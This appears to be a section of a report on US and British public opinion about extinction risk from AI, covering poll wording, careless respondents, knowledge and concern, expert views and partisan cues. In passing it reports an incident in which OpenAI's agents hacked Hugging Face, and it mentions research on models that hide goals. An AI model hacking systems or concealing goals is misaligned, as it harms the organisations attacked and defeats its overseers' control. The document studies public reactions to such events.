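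Results for young people need particular caution. In YouGov's second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. If 15% of the younger group answered carelessly and all of them said they were concerned, the true share would be about 53%, so most of the age gap would remain. In the Heartland Institute's survey, 41% of young voters supported handing most policy decisions to an AI, and the same correction would reduce that to about 31%.

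### A short test for a headline figure

A reader who sees a striking percentage about AI can check it with a few questions.

1. What were the exact words, and what else could people have chosen? A figure published without either is worth very little.
2. Which answers did the pollster or journalist add together or leave out? Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the reverse. Those two numbers suggest a pessimistic public, but 43% had said that risks and benefits were equal.
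3. What had respondents just read or answered? The full questionnaire will show this, if the pollster has published it.
4. Where would someone with no opinion have ended up? If the easiest answer was "agree", or there was no "don't know", some of them are probably in the headline.
5. Is the figure small, or about young people, and does it come from an opt-in panel? Subtracting 4 points gives a rough idea of what careless answers could have added to a small figure for all adults, and for the young the correction should be larger. A result of 5% may then be nearly zero.
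6. Has another pollster asked the question differently and found something similar? Agreement between two polls means more when they used different panels, different answer scales and different words for the fear.

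## What people know about AI, and whether knowledge predicts fear

People who know more about AI tend to expect more good from it, but they are about as worried as everyone else about many of its dangers. The few results on extinction show almost no link between knowledge and fear. These results are weak evidence of what a well-informed public would think, because surveys rarely test whether people know the facts that the argument about extinction depends on.

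Researchers and pollsters measure knowledge of AI in several ways. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) lists three measures of AI literacy, which is roughly the ability to judge AI systems and use them well: knowledge tests, people's ratings of their own knowledge, and practical projects. Pollsters also ask how often people use AI, and some ask whether they have worked in the technology industry. One person can score very differently on these measures. For example, an office worker may use a chatbot every day without knowing how its developers trained it.

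### How the public scores

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Americans are also hearing more about it. According to Dreksler and colleagues, the share who told Pew they had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023. It reached 47% in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults (Pew Research Center, 2025).

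People's ratings of their own AI knowledge depend on what they think they are rating. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 68% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 53% said they knew which products and services use it. People can also be too confident. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll (2025), 54% of Americans felt at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether AI or a person had produced something online, and 56% had at some point mistaken something made by AI for the real thing. At least 10% (54 + 56 − 100) must have been in both groups, although some of them may have become better at spotting fakes after a mistake.

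Few surveys test knowledge directly. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest that does, asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 about "hallucinations", the false claims that AI systems sometimes make up. Respondents said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each survey statement, and the table counts agreement or disagreement of any strength.

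| Statement (paraphrased) | Right answer | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's answer may be wrong even if it sounds definite | Agree | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| An AI with internet access never makes things up | Disagree | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| AI may answer a factual question wrongly | Agree | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| A well-written prompt always gets the truth from AI | Disagree | 51% | 18% | 31% |
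| AI makes things up only when people misuse it | Disagree | 49% | 15% | 36% |

The average score was 61%. People who didn't get an item right were much more likely to choose the neutral answer than the wrong one, which suggests that most of them knew they didn't know the answer. The scores may slightly overstate what the public knows. An average of 70% were right on the two statements where the correct answer was to agree, compared with 56% on the three where it was to disagree. A tendency to agree with any statement would produce this kind of gap, though the last two statements may just be harder.

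Only 40% said they knew what it means to say AI is hallucinating, though more than 40% answered each of the five statements correctly. Many people have evidently noticed that chatbots make things up but haven't learned the word for it, so relying on self-ratings would have underestimated their knowledge.

Older tests asked about different facts, and people scored lower on them. In a 2018 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 28% of US adults knew that Netflix or Amazon used AI to recommend products, and 36% knew that Facebook used it to tag photos. In a British survey from 2019 or earlier, 42% could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought it meant robots.

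None of these facts has much to do with extinction. The closest item in the survey by Eom and colleagues was the statement that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do. 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. Someone who agrees has little reason to fear a loss of control, though they may well fear the humans giving the instructions. But the statement is too vague to test knowledge, because it could mean that people start these systems, which is true, or that the systems always follow instructions, which is false.

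Estimates of how many people use AI also depend on the question. In March 2026, 27% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they had never used AI tools. At about the same time, only 16% told Annenberg Public Policy Center that they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month. Anyone who has never used AI also hasn't used it in the past month, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first if both polls measured the same thing. Quinnipiac gave people a list of activities such as writing and analysing data. Someone who only sees AI summaries in search results might not count that as using AI tools, but could truthfully tell Annenberg they had interacted with AI. In Annenberg's next survey, in June and July, 34% had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month and 21% had not used it at all.

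### How knowledge relates to concern

Dreksler and colleagues conclude from their review that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can also be more worried about certain risks or uses. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July survey shows a similar pattern for AI use. This table gives the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

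| Effect on | Did not use AI in the past month | Used it once to a few times | Used it many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The 25-point gap in the first row is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 10 points. The last two rows show no gap. When Annenberg asked about medical research in the spring, 72% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 31% of non-users. Heavy users seem hopeful about what AI can do for them and for medicine, but no less worried about their data or their jobs.

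People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so the fact that users are more hopeful doesn't show that using AI made them so. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in its spring and summer surveys, yet the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%, so some people had evidently stopped using AI. If they stopped because they had come to dislike it, non-users would look more negative even if using AI had changed nobody's mind.

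Young people use AI more than older people and are more pessimistic about it, even though individuals who use AI more tend to be less pessimistic. Among adults under 30, 37% were heavy users and 47% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 21% and 30% of people aged 65 and over. Since heavy users are younger than average, comparing users and non-users of the same age would probably show a gap wider than 25 points.

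The results for education are similar to those for AI use. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 28% of people with a four-year college degree expected AI to be highly beneficial for society, compared with 21% of those with no more than a high-school education. But 48% of each group expected it to be highly risky. A degree is only a rough guide to knowledge of AI, and graduates also tend to have higher incomes and different jobs.

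The evidence on extinction is thinner. In YouGov's early 2026 poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents. But technology workers were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51%, compared with 45% overall), because fewer of them gave no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, 46% of technology workers (43 / 94) and 48% of all respondents (41 / 86) were concerned. The poll provides almost no evidence about people who build AI, because the question was about any technology and the group includes anyone who has ever sold software or answered phones for a technology company.

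Self-rated knowledge does no better as a predictor. In the Clearer Thinking study, its correlation with overall concern about AI was −0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Some of this weakness could come from unreliable answers, which pull correlations towards zero. A standard correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

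Annenberg's panel gives a rough idea of how reliable such answers are. Over four months, people's answers correlated with their earlier ones at 0.56 for how much they had heard about AI and 0.64 for its expected impact. With these reliabilities, a measured correlation would be about 0.6 times the true one (the square root of 0.56 × 0.64), so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.18. Correcting the Clearer Thinking result by the same factor would still give a correlation of only −0.1. This correction may be too large, because real changes of mind also make answers less consistent over four months.

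*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it, because it seemed more magical to them. This is mostly compatible with the Annenberg figures, because the paper measured interest in using AI, while Annenberg asked what AI would do to the country. Someone can enjoy a chatbot and still expect AI to be bad for society. Annenberg's heavy users also aren't necessarily knowledgeable, since some of them could be people who find AI magical. Differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the link between knowing less and being more willing to use AI, so the link is poor evidence on whether people who know more fear extinction more or less.

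Trends over time don't show whether knowledge predicts fear either. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Self-rated knowledge was also higher in 2026 than in 2024, but news about AI could have caused both increases.

Across countries, use of AI appears to go with trust in it. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China and Nigeria, over 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in it was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly, and between 40% and 48% trusted it. But online samples in poorer countries include too many young, urban and educated people, and countries also differ in how fast their economies are growing and what people hope new technology will bring.

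### Do people contradict themselves?

An informed opinion should fit with a person's other beliefs. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov asked 1,770 US adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point.

| Prediction (paraphrased) | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
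| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

Most people thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and most also thought it would probably destroy humanity. These beliefs can both be true, even though they look contradictory. AI would not need to be more intelligent than people to kill them. A virus can kill people without any intelligence, and a mediocre AI system in control of nuclear missiles could do enormous damage. AI could also equal humans at every intellectual task without surpassing them, or help cure cancer and destroy humanity later.

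The two predictions hardest to reconcile are that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too advanced for humans to control. At least 24% of the sample (61 + 63 − 100) called both likely, and as many as 61% may have.

Even those people may not have contradicted themselves. Millions of AI systems working at high speed could be too many to control even if none of them were smarter than a person. Also, two predictions that can't both come true can each have a 40% chance, and some people would call 40% "somewhat likely". The shares who answered "very likely" were 22% and 25%, so it is possible that nobody gave that answer to both.

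The same reasoning applies to three predictions. The percentages of people who called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, that it would do any intellectual task and that it would destroy humanity add up to 178%. The total would have to exceed 200% to guarantee that someone called all three likely, so possibly no one in the sample did. YouGov would have to count the combinations in individual answers to find out how many people gave all three answers.

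Another poll gives a stronger reason to doubt that 61% of Americans really expected AI never to surpass human intelligence. When YouGov asked a few months later whether any technology would become more intelligent than people, 19% said this had already happened, 46% said it was likely to happen eventually and only 23% said it was unlikely.

The first question made agreement easy because it combined the prediction with the uncontroversial statement that AI will keep improving, and it had no "not sure" option. Between 53% and 64% of respondents called each of the five predictions likely, whether hopeful or grim, as would happen if many people called any vague prediction about the future somewhat likely. Many Americans probably have no settled view on whether AI will overtake human intelligence. This is a reason to be careful with the figure of 53% for the destruction of humanity, which came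 from the same set of questions.

### How experts compare with the public

AI experts expect far more benefit from AI than the public does. Stanford HAI reports two Pew surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 US adults and one of 1,013 US-based experts who had written papers or given presentations for AI conferences.

| Expect AI to have a positive effect over 20 years on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
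| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Knowledge may explain part of these gaps, but experts also differ from the public in other ways. They chose to work on AI, many earn a good living from it, and people who think it will be a disaster are less likely to join the field. A call-centre worker who expects AI to be bad for jobs may know less than an expert about the technology but much more about call centres.

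Experts also disagree with one another. For example, 39% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 19% expected more. Among the public, 64% expected fewer and 5% expected more.

People's pessimism about AI does not seem to come from overestimating how fast it is advancing. According to Stanford HAI, a forecasting project found that when the public and experts differed in their forecasts of AI's capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

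The standard expert figures on extinction are now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. Depending on the version of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. As recently as March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, used the 2023 survey as its benchmark for expert opinion.

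Wording affected the researchers' answers as well. One version of the question asked only about humans' inability to control AI leading to these outcomes, and its median was 10%, higher than for the question about AI causing them in any way. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause them, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different researchers answered each version, so none of them contradicted themselves, but as a group they were no more coherent on this point than the Americans who worried more about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause.

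In a Rethink Priorities survey, the public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 15%. That is higher than the researchers' 5%, even though the researchers' figure also covers permanent disempowerment. But people who answered 50% because they had no idea may have inflated the public's figure.

The public and experts can disagree about policy even when their forecasts are similar. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI that has experiences such as pleasure and pain. The median chance that such a system would exist by 2034 was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public, and the two groups' overall forecasts did not differ significantly. But 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build one, compared with 17% of researchers,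 and 66% of the public thought governments should regulate immediately, compared with 41% of researchers.

Some of this disagreement is about danger, since 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. The rest may come from values, such as how much risk people are willing to accept for the sake of progress. Teaching the public more about AI might not bring its policy preferences closer to researchers'.

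### Estimating what a fully informed public would think

Political scientists have a method for estimating what people would think if everyone knew as much as the best-informed. Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, applied it to US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 and estimated that incumbent presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have done with fully informed voters. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied the idea to opinions on policy. The method compares poorly informed people with well-informed people of the same age, sex, education, income and so on, and assumes that the first group would think like the second if they knew as much. A simple version is

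y = a + bK + cD + d(K × D)

Here y is the probability that a person holds an opinion, K is their score on a knowledge test, from 0 to 1, and D is a demographic characteristic, such as being under 40. A real model would include many such characteristics. The researcher estimates a, b, c and d from the survey. The last term is an interaction, which lets the effect of knowledge on opinion differ between groups. The researcher then sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves D as it is, and averages the predictions using the survey weights.

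For example, suppose a survey asks whether there is a high risk of extinction from AI and the estimated model is

y = 0.40 − 0.20K + 0.05D + 0.30(K × D)

where D is 1 for people under 40, who make up 40% of adults, and 0 for everyone else. These numbers are invented. If both age groups have an average test score of 0.5, the results are:

| Group | See a high risk now | Would see one if fully informed |
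|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 55% |
| 40 and over | 30% | 20% |
| All adults | 38% | 34% |

Full knowledge lowers the total by only 4 points, but it moves the age groups in opposite directions and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 35. Without the interaction term, the model would estimate the same effect of knowledge for both groups.

The main objection is that knowledge is not randomly assigned. Someone who already fears AI may read about it because of that fear, and someone who loves gadgets may know a lot about AI and fear it less. Both patterns would look like effects of knowledge in the model. Researchers can control for age or education, but not for traits the survey didn't measure, and surveys rarely measure how much people like gadgets.

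In the Annenberg data from the summer of 2026, 39% of all respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This 10-point gap does not show that knowing more about AI would make the public less pessimistic. Some heavy users use AI a lot because they already thought well of it, and others may know very little about how it works. Experiments that give information to a random half of a sample avoid this problem, although they can teach people only a few facts at a time.

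The main polls on extinction from AI report totals and breakdowns by group, but they do not estimate informed opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* says comparatively little research has examined how people with different levels of familiarity judge the risk. The survey by Eom and colleagues has the test questions needed to model informed opinion, but its published results contain no question on extinction.

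A pollster could combine the two, but would need a different test. It should cover facts that both sides of the argument accept, such as how developers train AI systems and what researchers have found in experiments with models that hide a goal. It should include facts that sceptics think people overlook, or a high score might only mean someone had read a lot of warnings. Respondents should answer the question about extinction before the test, since a question about AI systems with hidden goals could frighten them.

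## How leaders, parties and events shape opinion

Few people have worked through the argument that AI could cause extinction, so most must get their opinion of it from leaders they trust, events in the news or stories. Since 2023 the two main American parties have moved apart on AI, which suggests that many people have followed their party's leaders. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans have turned against data centres while their president defends them, and about a quarter of Republicans still saw a high risk of extinction weeks after he called it a hoax.

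### How an elite cue works

A politician's statement can change someone's answer to a pollster only if the person hears it, accepts it, and recalls it when the pollster asks. In Zaller's theory, people reject messages that conflict with their values only if they know enough about politics to notice the conflict. They often notice it because a leader they trust has pointed it out. People who follow politics closely hear the most messages and are the best at rejecting those from the other side.

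The first two steps multiply:

share who take in a message = share who hear it × share of hearers who accept it

As an invented example, suppose 60% of each party hear President Trump call extinction from AI a hoax. If 50% of the Republicans who hear him believe him, and 5% of the Democrats who do, then 30% of all Republicans and 3% of all Democrats have a new reason to dismiss the risk. Fewer than 30% of Republicans would change their poll answers, because some already dismissed the risk and others would be thinking of something else when polled.

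A leader's cue can also push people away. Particle's *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised experiment by Politico and Public First in which the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill he endorsed. His opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him. If opinion on AI responds to Trump in the same way, some Democrats will worry more about AI because he tells people not to.

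If people take their views from leaders, supporters of the two parties should hold similar views while their leaders agree or say nothing, and move apart once the leaders disagree, with the largest split among committed partisans. If people learn from events, such as an AI system hacking a company, concern should rise in every group. The two explanations predict the same thing when leaders of both parties react to an event in the same way.

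American politicians were not very divided over AI at first. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over new laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties and identified four things that could end that support: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, the interest groups that take part, and the policy area the issue ends up in.

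### The parties have changed places

Pew Research Center has the longest record of party differences on AI. The table shows what share of each party's supporters, including independents who lean towards the party, feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
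| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, as we would expect if people were learning from events. Since then it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely moved. This pattern fits cue-taking, because committed partisans hear more from their own leaders and accept more of what they hear.

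YouGov found that concern about extinction from AI rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives. Perhaps nothing influenced conservatives, or perhaps alarming news and reassurance from leaders cancelled each other out.

Several cues could have caused the split. After returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October his AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a regulatory strategy "based on fear-mongering". In December, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* argues that this order made clear where each political faction stood. The Washington Times (2026)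 reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats' opinions have since worsened and Republicans' have improved. Democrats could have concluded that the AI industry was now aligned with Republicans without hearing anything about extinction.

The Republican share had already fallen from 59% to 55% by 2024, before any of this, so something else may have contributed, such as people getting used to AI.

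Conservatives are also more likely to use AI regularly, but this explains little of the gap in concern between them and liberals. In March 2026, 28% of very conservative Americans said they used AI regularly, compared with 18% of the very liberal, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026). In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. Even if using AI caused that whole difference, 10 points more regular use would lower concern by only about 2.5 points (0.10 × 25), compared with a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's September figures.

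### Why the 2026 polls seem to disagree

Some polls from 2026 show the parties far apart and others show almost no difference. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* in which Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. But in Politico's poll that month, Talking Points Memo saw little difference between the parties on whether AI would destroy humanity. The table adds a spring survey from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and the October poll by Ipsos for ABC News. The Politico rows compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump.

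| Interviews in 2026 | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| 13 to 15 September | Politico/Public First | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| 13 to 15 September | Politico/Public First | Almost certain or a significant risk | 43% | 34% | 9 |
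| 18 to 21 September | Economist/YouGov | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 9 to 13 October | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

In the Politico poll, similar shares of Harris and Trump voters chose "almost certain", but a further 26% of Harris voters chose "significant", compared with 17% of Trump voters, according to The Blaze. With the two answers combined, the gap is 9 points. If the sample included about 650 voters for each candidate, the margin of error on that gap is about 5 points, so the gap is probably real.

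Trump and Harris voters may differ even though both groups came out at 17%, if bogus respondents were more likely to say they voted for Trump, as they were in Pew's 2024 test. Suppose 10% of the apparent Trump voters and 5% of the apparent Harris voters clicked without reading and all picked the most alarming answer. The true figures would then be about 8% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters.

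Party loyalty can also shape answers more when a question is broad. "The risks of AI" include job losses and other harms besides extinction, so calling them very serious is close to saying that one is against AI. A question about the chance of one outcome gives people less opportunity to express a general opinion of the industry.

Timing could explain some of the rest. Politico's interviews began the day before Trump's "hoax" post and ended the day after it, so many respondents won't have heard of the post. The gap on extinction was 9 points then and 16 in October, as cue-taking would predict. But the questions differed, and chance alone could produce a change of about 7 points with samples of this size.

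In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) had stressed how little AI divided the parties, though the divide was small only compared with the gaps on other issues. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points. This was the smallest gap of the eight, while those on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Annenberg suggests that AI was too new for the parties to have established positions.

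In another spring poll, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. At about the same time, YouGov found Democrats more concerned about technology ending humanity. As late as March 2026, then, which party appeared more worried could depend on the question asked. Conservatives may react more strongly to the idea of losing control than to extinction, or the two samples may have differed.

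### What the timing of events can prove

The Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) and WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) describe the September dispute between Trump and the leaders of AI companies. The table lists the dispute alongside the polls.

| 2026 | Event | Polling |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 28 June | | Pew finds Democrats more concerned than Republicans |
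| July | OpenAI's agents hack the AI company Hugging Face | Annenberg finishes its second survey on 19 July |
| Early September | Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a ban on superintelligence | |
| 12 September | Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI development; OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree | |
| 13 to 15 September | Trump calls AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax on the 14th | Politico/Public First |
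| 18 to 21 September | | Economist/YouGov |
| Later in September | Trump meets technology leaders, who he says signed a "constitution" to police themselves | |
| 9 to 13 October | | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos |

Trump's post on the 14th was his third attack in three days on calls for AI safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he rejects too (The Indian Express, 2026, *'A sick conspiracy'*). The comparison gave supporters who had no view on AI an easy cue, because they already knew which side they were on over climate change.

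But Trump's posts can't have started the division. Pew Research Center conducted *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) in the last week of June, before the July hack and the September dispute, and Democrats were already the more concerned party.

It is easier to rule out causes from the timing of a change in opinion than to identify them. A change after Trump's post could have come from the post, from Amodei's warning two days earlier, or from other news that week. Politicians also watch the polls, so a leader may adopt a position because supporters already hold it.

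Britain offers a rough comparison because few Britons follow either American party. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared the week of the warnings. The growing worry suggests that people can become more afraid without a cue from either party, though British worry may have been rising before September.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys are better for tracing change, because 1,241 people answered in both spring and summer. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The Republican rise is about twice its margin of error. Opposition rose in both parties, as we would expect if people learn from events, and Republicans moved away from a president who would soon blame opposition to data centres on a conspiracy. People can see a data centre, and they may connect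 it with their electricity bills. The overall outlook on AI hardly changed over the same months, with the share of Americans expecting it to harm the country going from 42% to 39%.

A pollster could test the effect of Trump's post by interviewing the same people just before and just after it, and calculating

effect = change among Republicans − change among Democrats

This assumes that both parties would have changed by the same amount without the post. It also counts a rise in Democratic concern as part of the effect, so the pollster should report each party's change separately. Public First could make a cruder check with its existing data by comparing Trump voters who answered before the post with those who answered after it. People who answer on the first day may differ from those who answer later, but the pollster can adjust for traits such as age and education.

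### Experiments on who gives the warning

To isolate the effect of the speaker, a researcher would give everyone the same warning and randomly vary its stated source, such as Trump, a Democratic senator, a company leader, a scientist or nobody. The available studies of AI messages don't do this.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. In late July, the script relied on warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Both sides then found the danger plausible, and many participants were horrified.

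This suggests that a specific event can persuade people who distrust the messenger. But the researchers changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. They also did not randomly assign people to scripts, and they were looking for a message in favour of safety rules. A randomised test might find a smaller effect.

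Conservatives also hear conflicting cues. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Each man said something different, so voters may have been responding to the message rather than the speaker. Still, a conservative who wants AI rules can find a prominent conservative who agrees. This may help explain why more Trump voters in Politico's poll wanted to pause AI development (44%) than to continue it (40%), even as Trump was attacking the idea of a pause.

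*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial due to run until November 2026, randomly assigns people to think about a part of their identity, such as their economic position, before they divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. It could show whether thinking about identity changes which problems people care about, but it doesn't vary who a warning comes from.

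### News coverage and science fiction

The July attack on Hugging Face was one of the most alarming AI incidents of the year, yet most of the people Engagious recruited in August knew nothing about it. Many Americans may have first heard of it from the September warnings, when it was already tied to a political argument.

News about extinction may also be less likely to make people act than news about ordinary harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Possible explanations discussed in the paper include that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. The result is compatible with high concern in polls, since people can believe a warning without acting on it.

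Measuring the effect of news coverage requires a comparison group. *Paper Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study that questioned Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw articles or videos about extinction from AI. The study had no comparison group, so participants' answers could have changed just because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a stronger design, randomly assigning participants to different reading packets, including a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks to society. Even this design measures opinion only right after reading, so it can't show whether any change lasts.

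Films give people a picture of the danger before they read any news. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who responded to the AP-NORC poll, brought up *Terminator* and told the Los Angeles Times, "People relate to that." After hearing about Hugging Face, participants in the Engagious groups mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*, though the script already included an acknowledgment that the risk sounded like Hollywood.

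Old films can't easily explain recent changes in opinion. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and in 2016 only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI as a likely cause of human extinction. But films may affect how people interpret new events. A viewer who remembers a film about a machine escaping its makers will grasp the Hugging Face story quickly, while another may dismiss it because it sounds like a film. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers would have to show a film to a random half of a sample and give everyone the same news report a few days later.

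### Does trusting an expert count as understanding?

An opinion taken from a trusted expert can arguably count as informed, because people form most of their beliefs by trusting others. Hardly anyone has checked the evidence that smoking causes cancer, but it would be strange to call everyone else uninformed. A knowledgeable person's belief is itself evidence, and choosing whom to trust takes judgement. People can ask whether the expert has been right before, whether other experts agree and what the expert stands to gain.

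On AI, people disagree most about whether industry leaders who call for caution are sincere. Sacks told AI companies to stop pretending that their motives for slowing down were purely altruistic, since they also had reason to fear lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* (2026). He was attacking their business sense, but a warning is normally more believable when it costs the speaker money. Albergotti, a technology journalist, thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

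A simple calculation shows how much the motive matters. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose two people both think there is a 2% chance that a company's next system is dangerous, and an 80% chance that its chief executive would warn the public if it were. The first thinks the executive would also warn about a safe system 8% of the time, so a warning multiplies the odds of danger by ten and raises this person's estimate from 2% to about 17%. The second thinks alarm is good publicity and puts the chance of a false alarm at 40%, so the same warning only doubles the odds and raises the estimate to about 4%. Both have reasoned correctly. When supporters of different parties react differently to Amodei, some of the difference may therefore come from different beliefs about company leaders rather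 than from blind loyalty.

The argument against relying on trust is that people learn a conclusion without the reasons for it. Someone who accepts an expert's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction can't tell whether safety standards would reduce that risk as much as a pause would, or whether a new discovery should change the estimate. And because AI experts disagree, people may choose to trust whichever expert their party likes.

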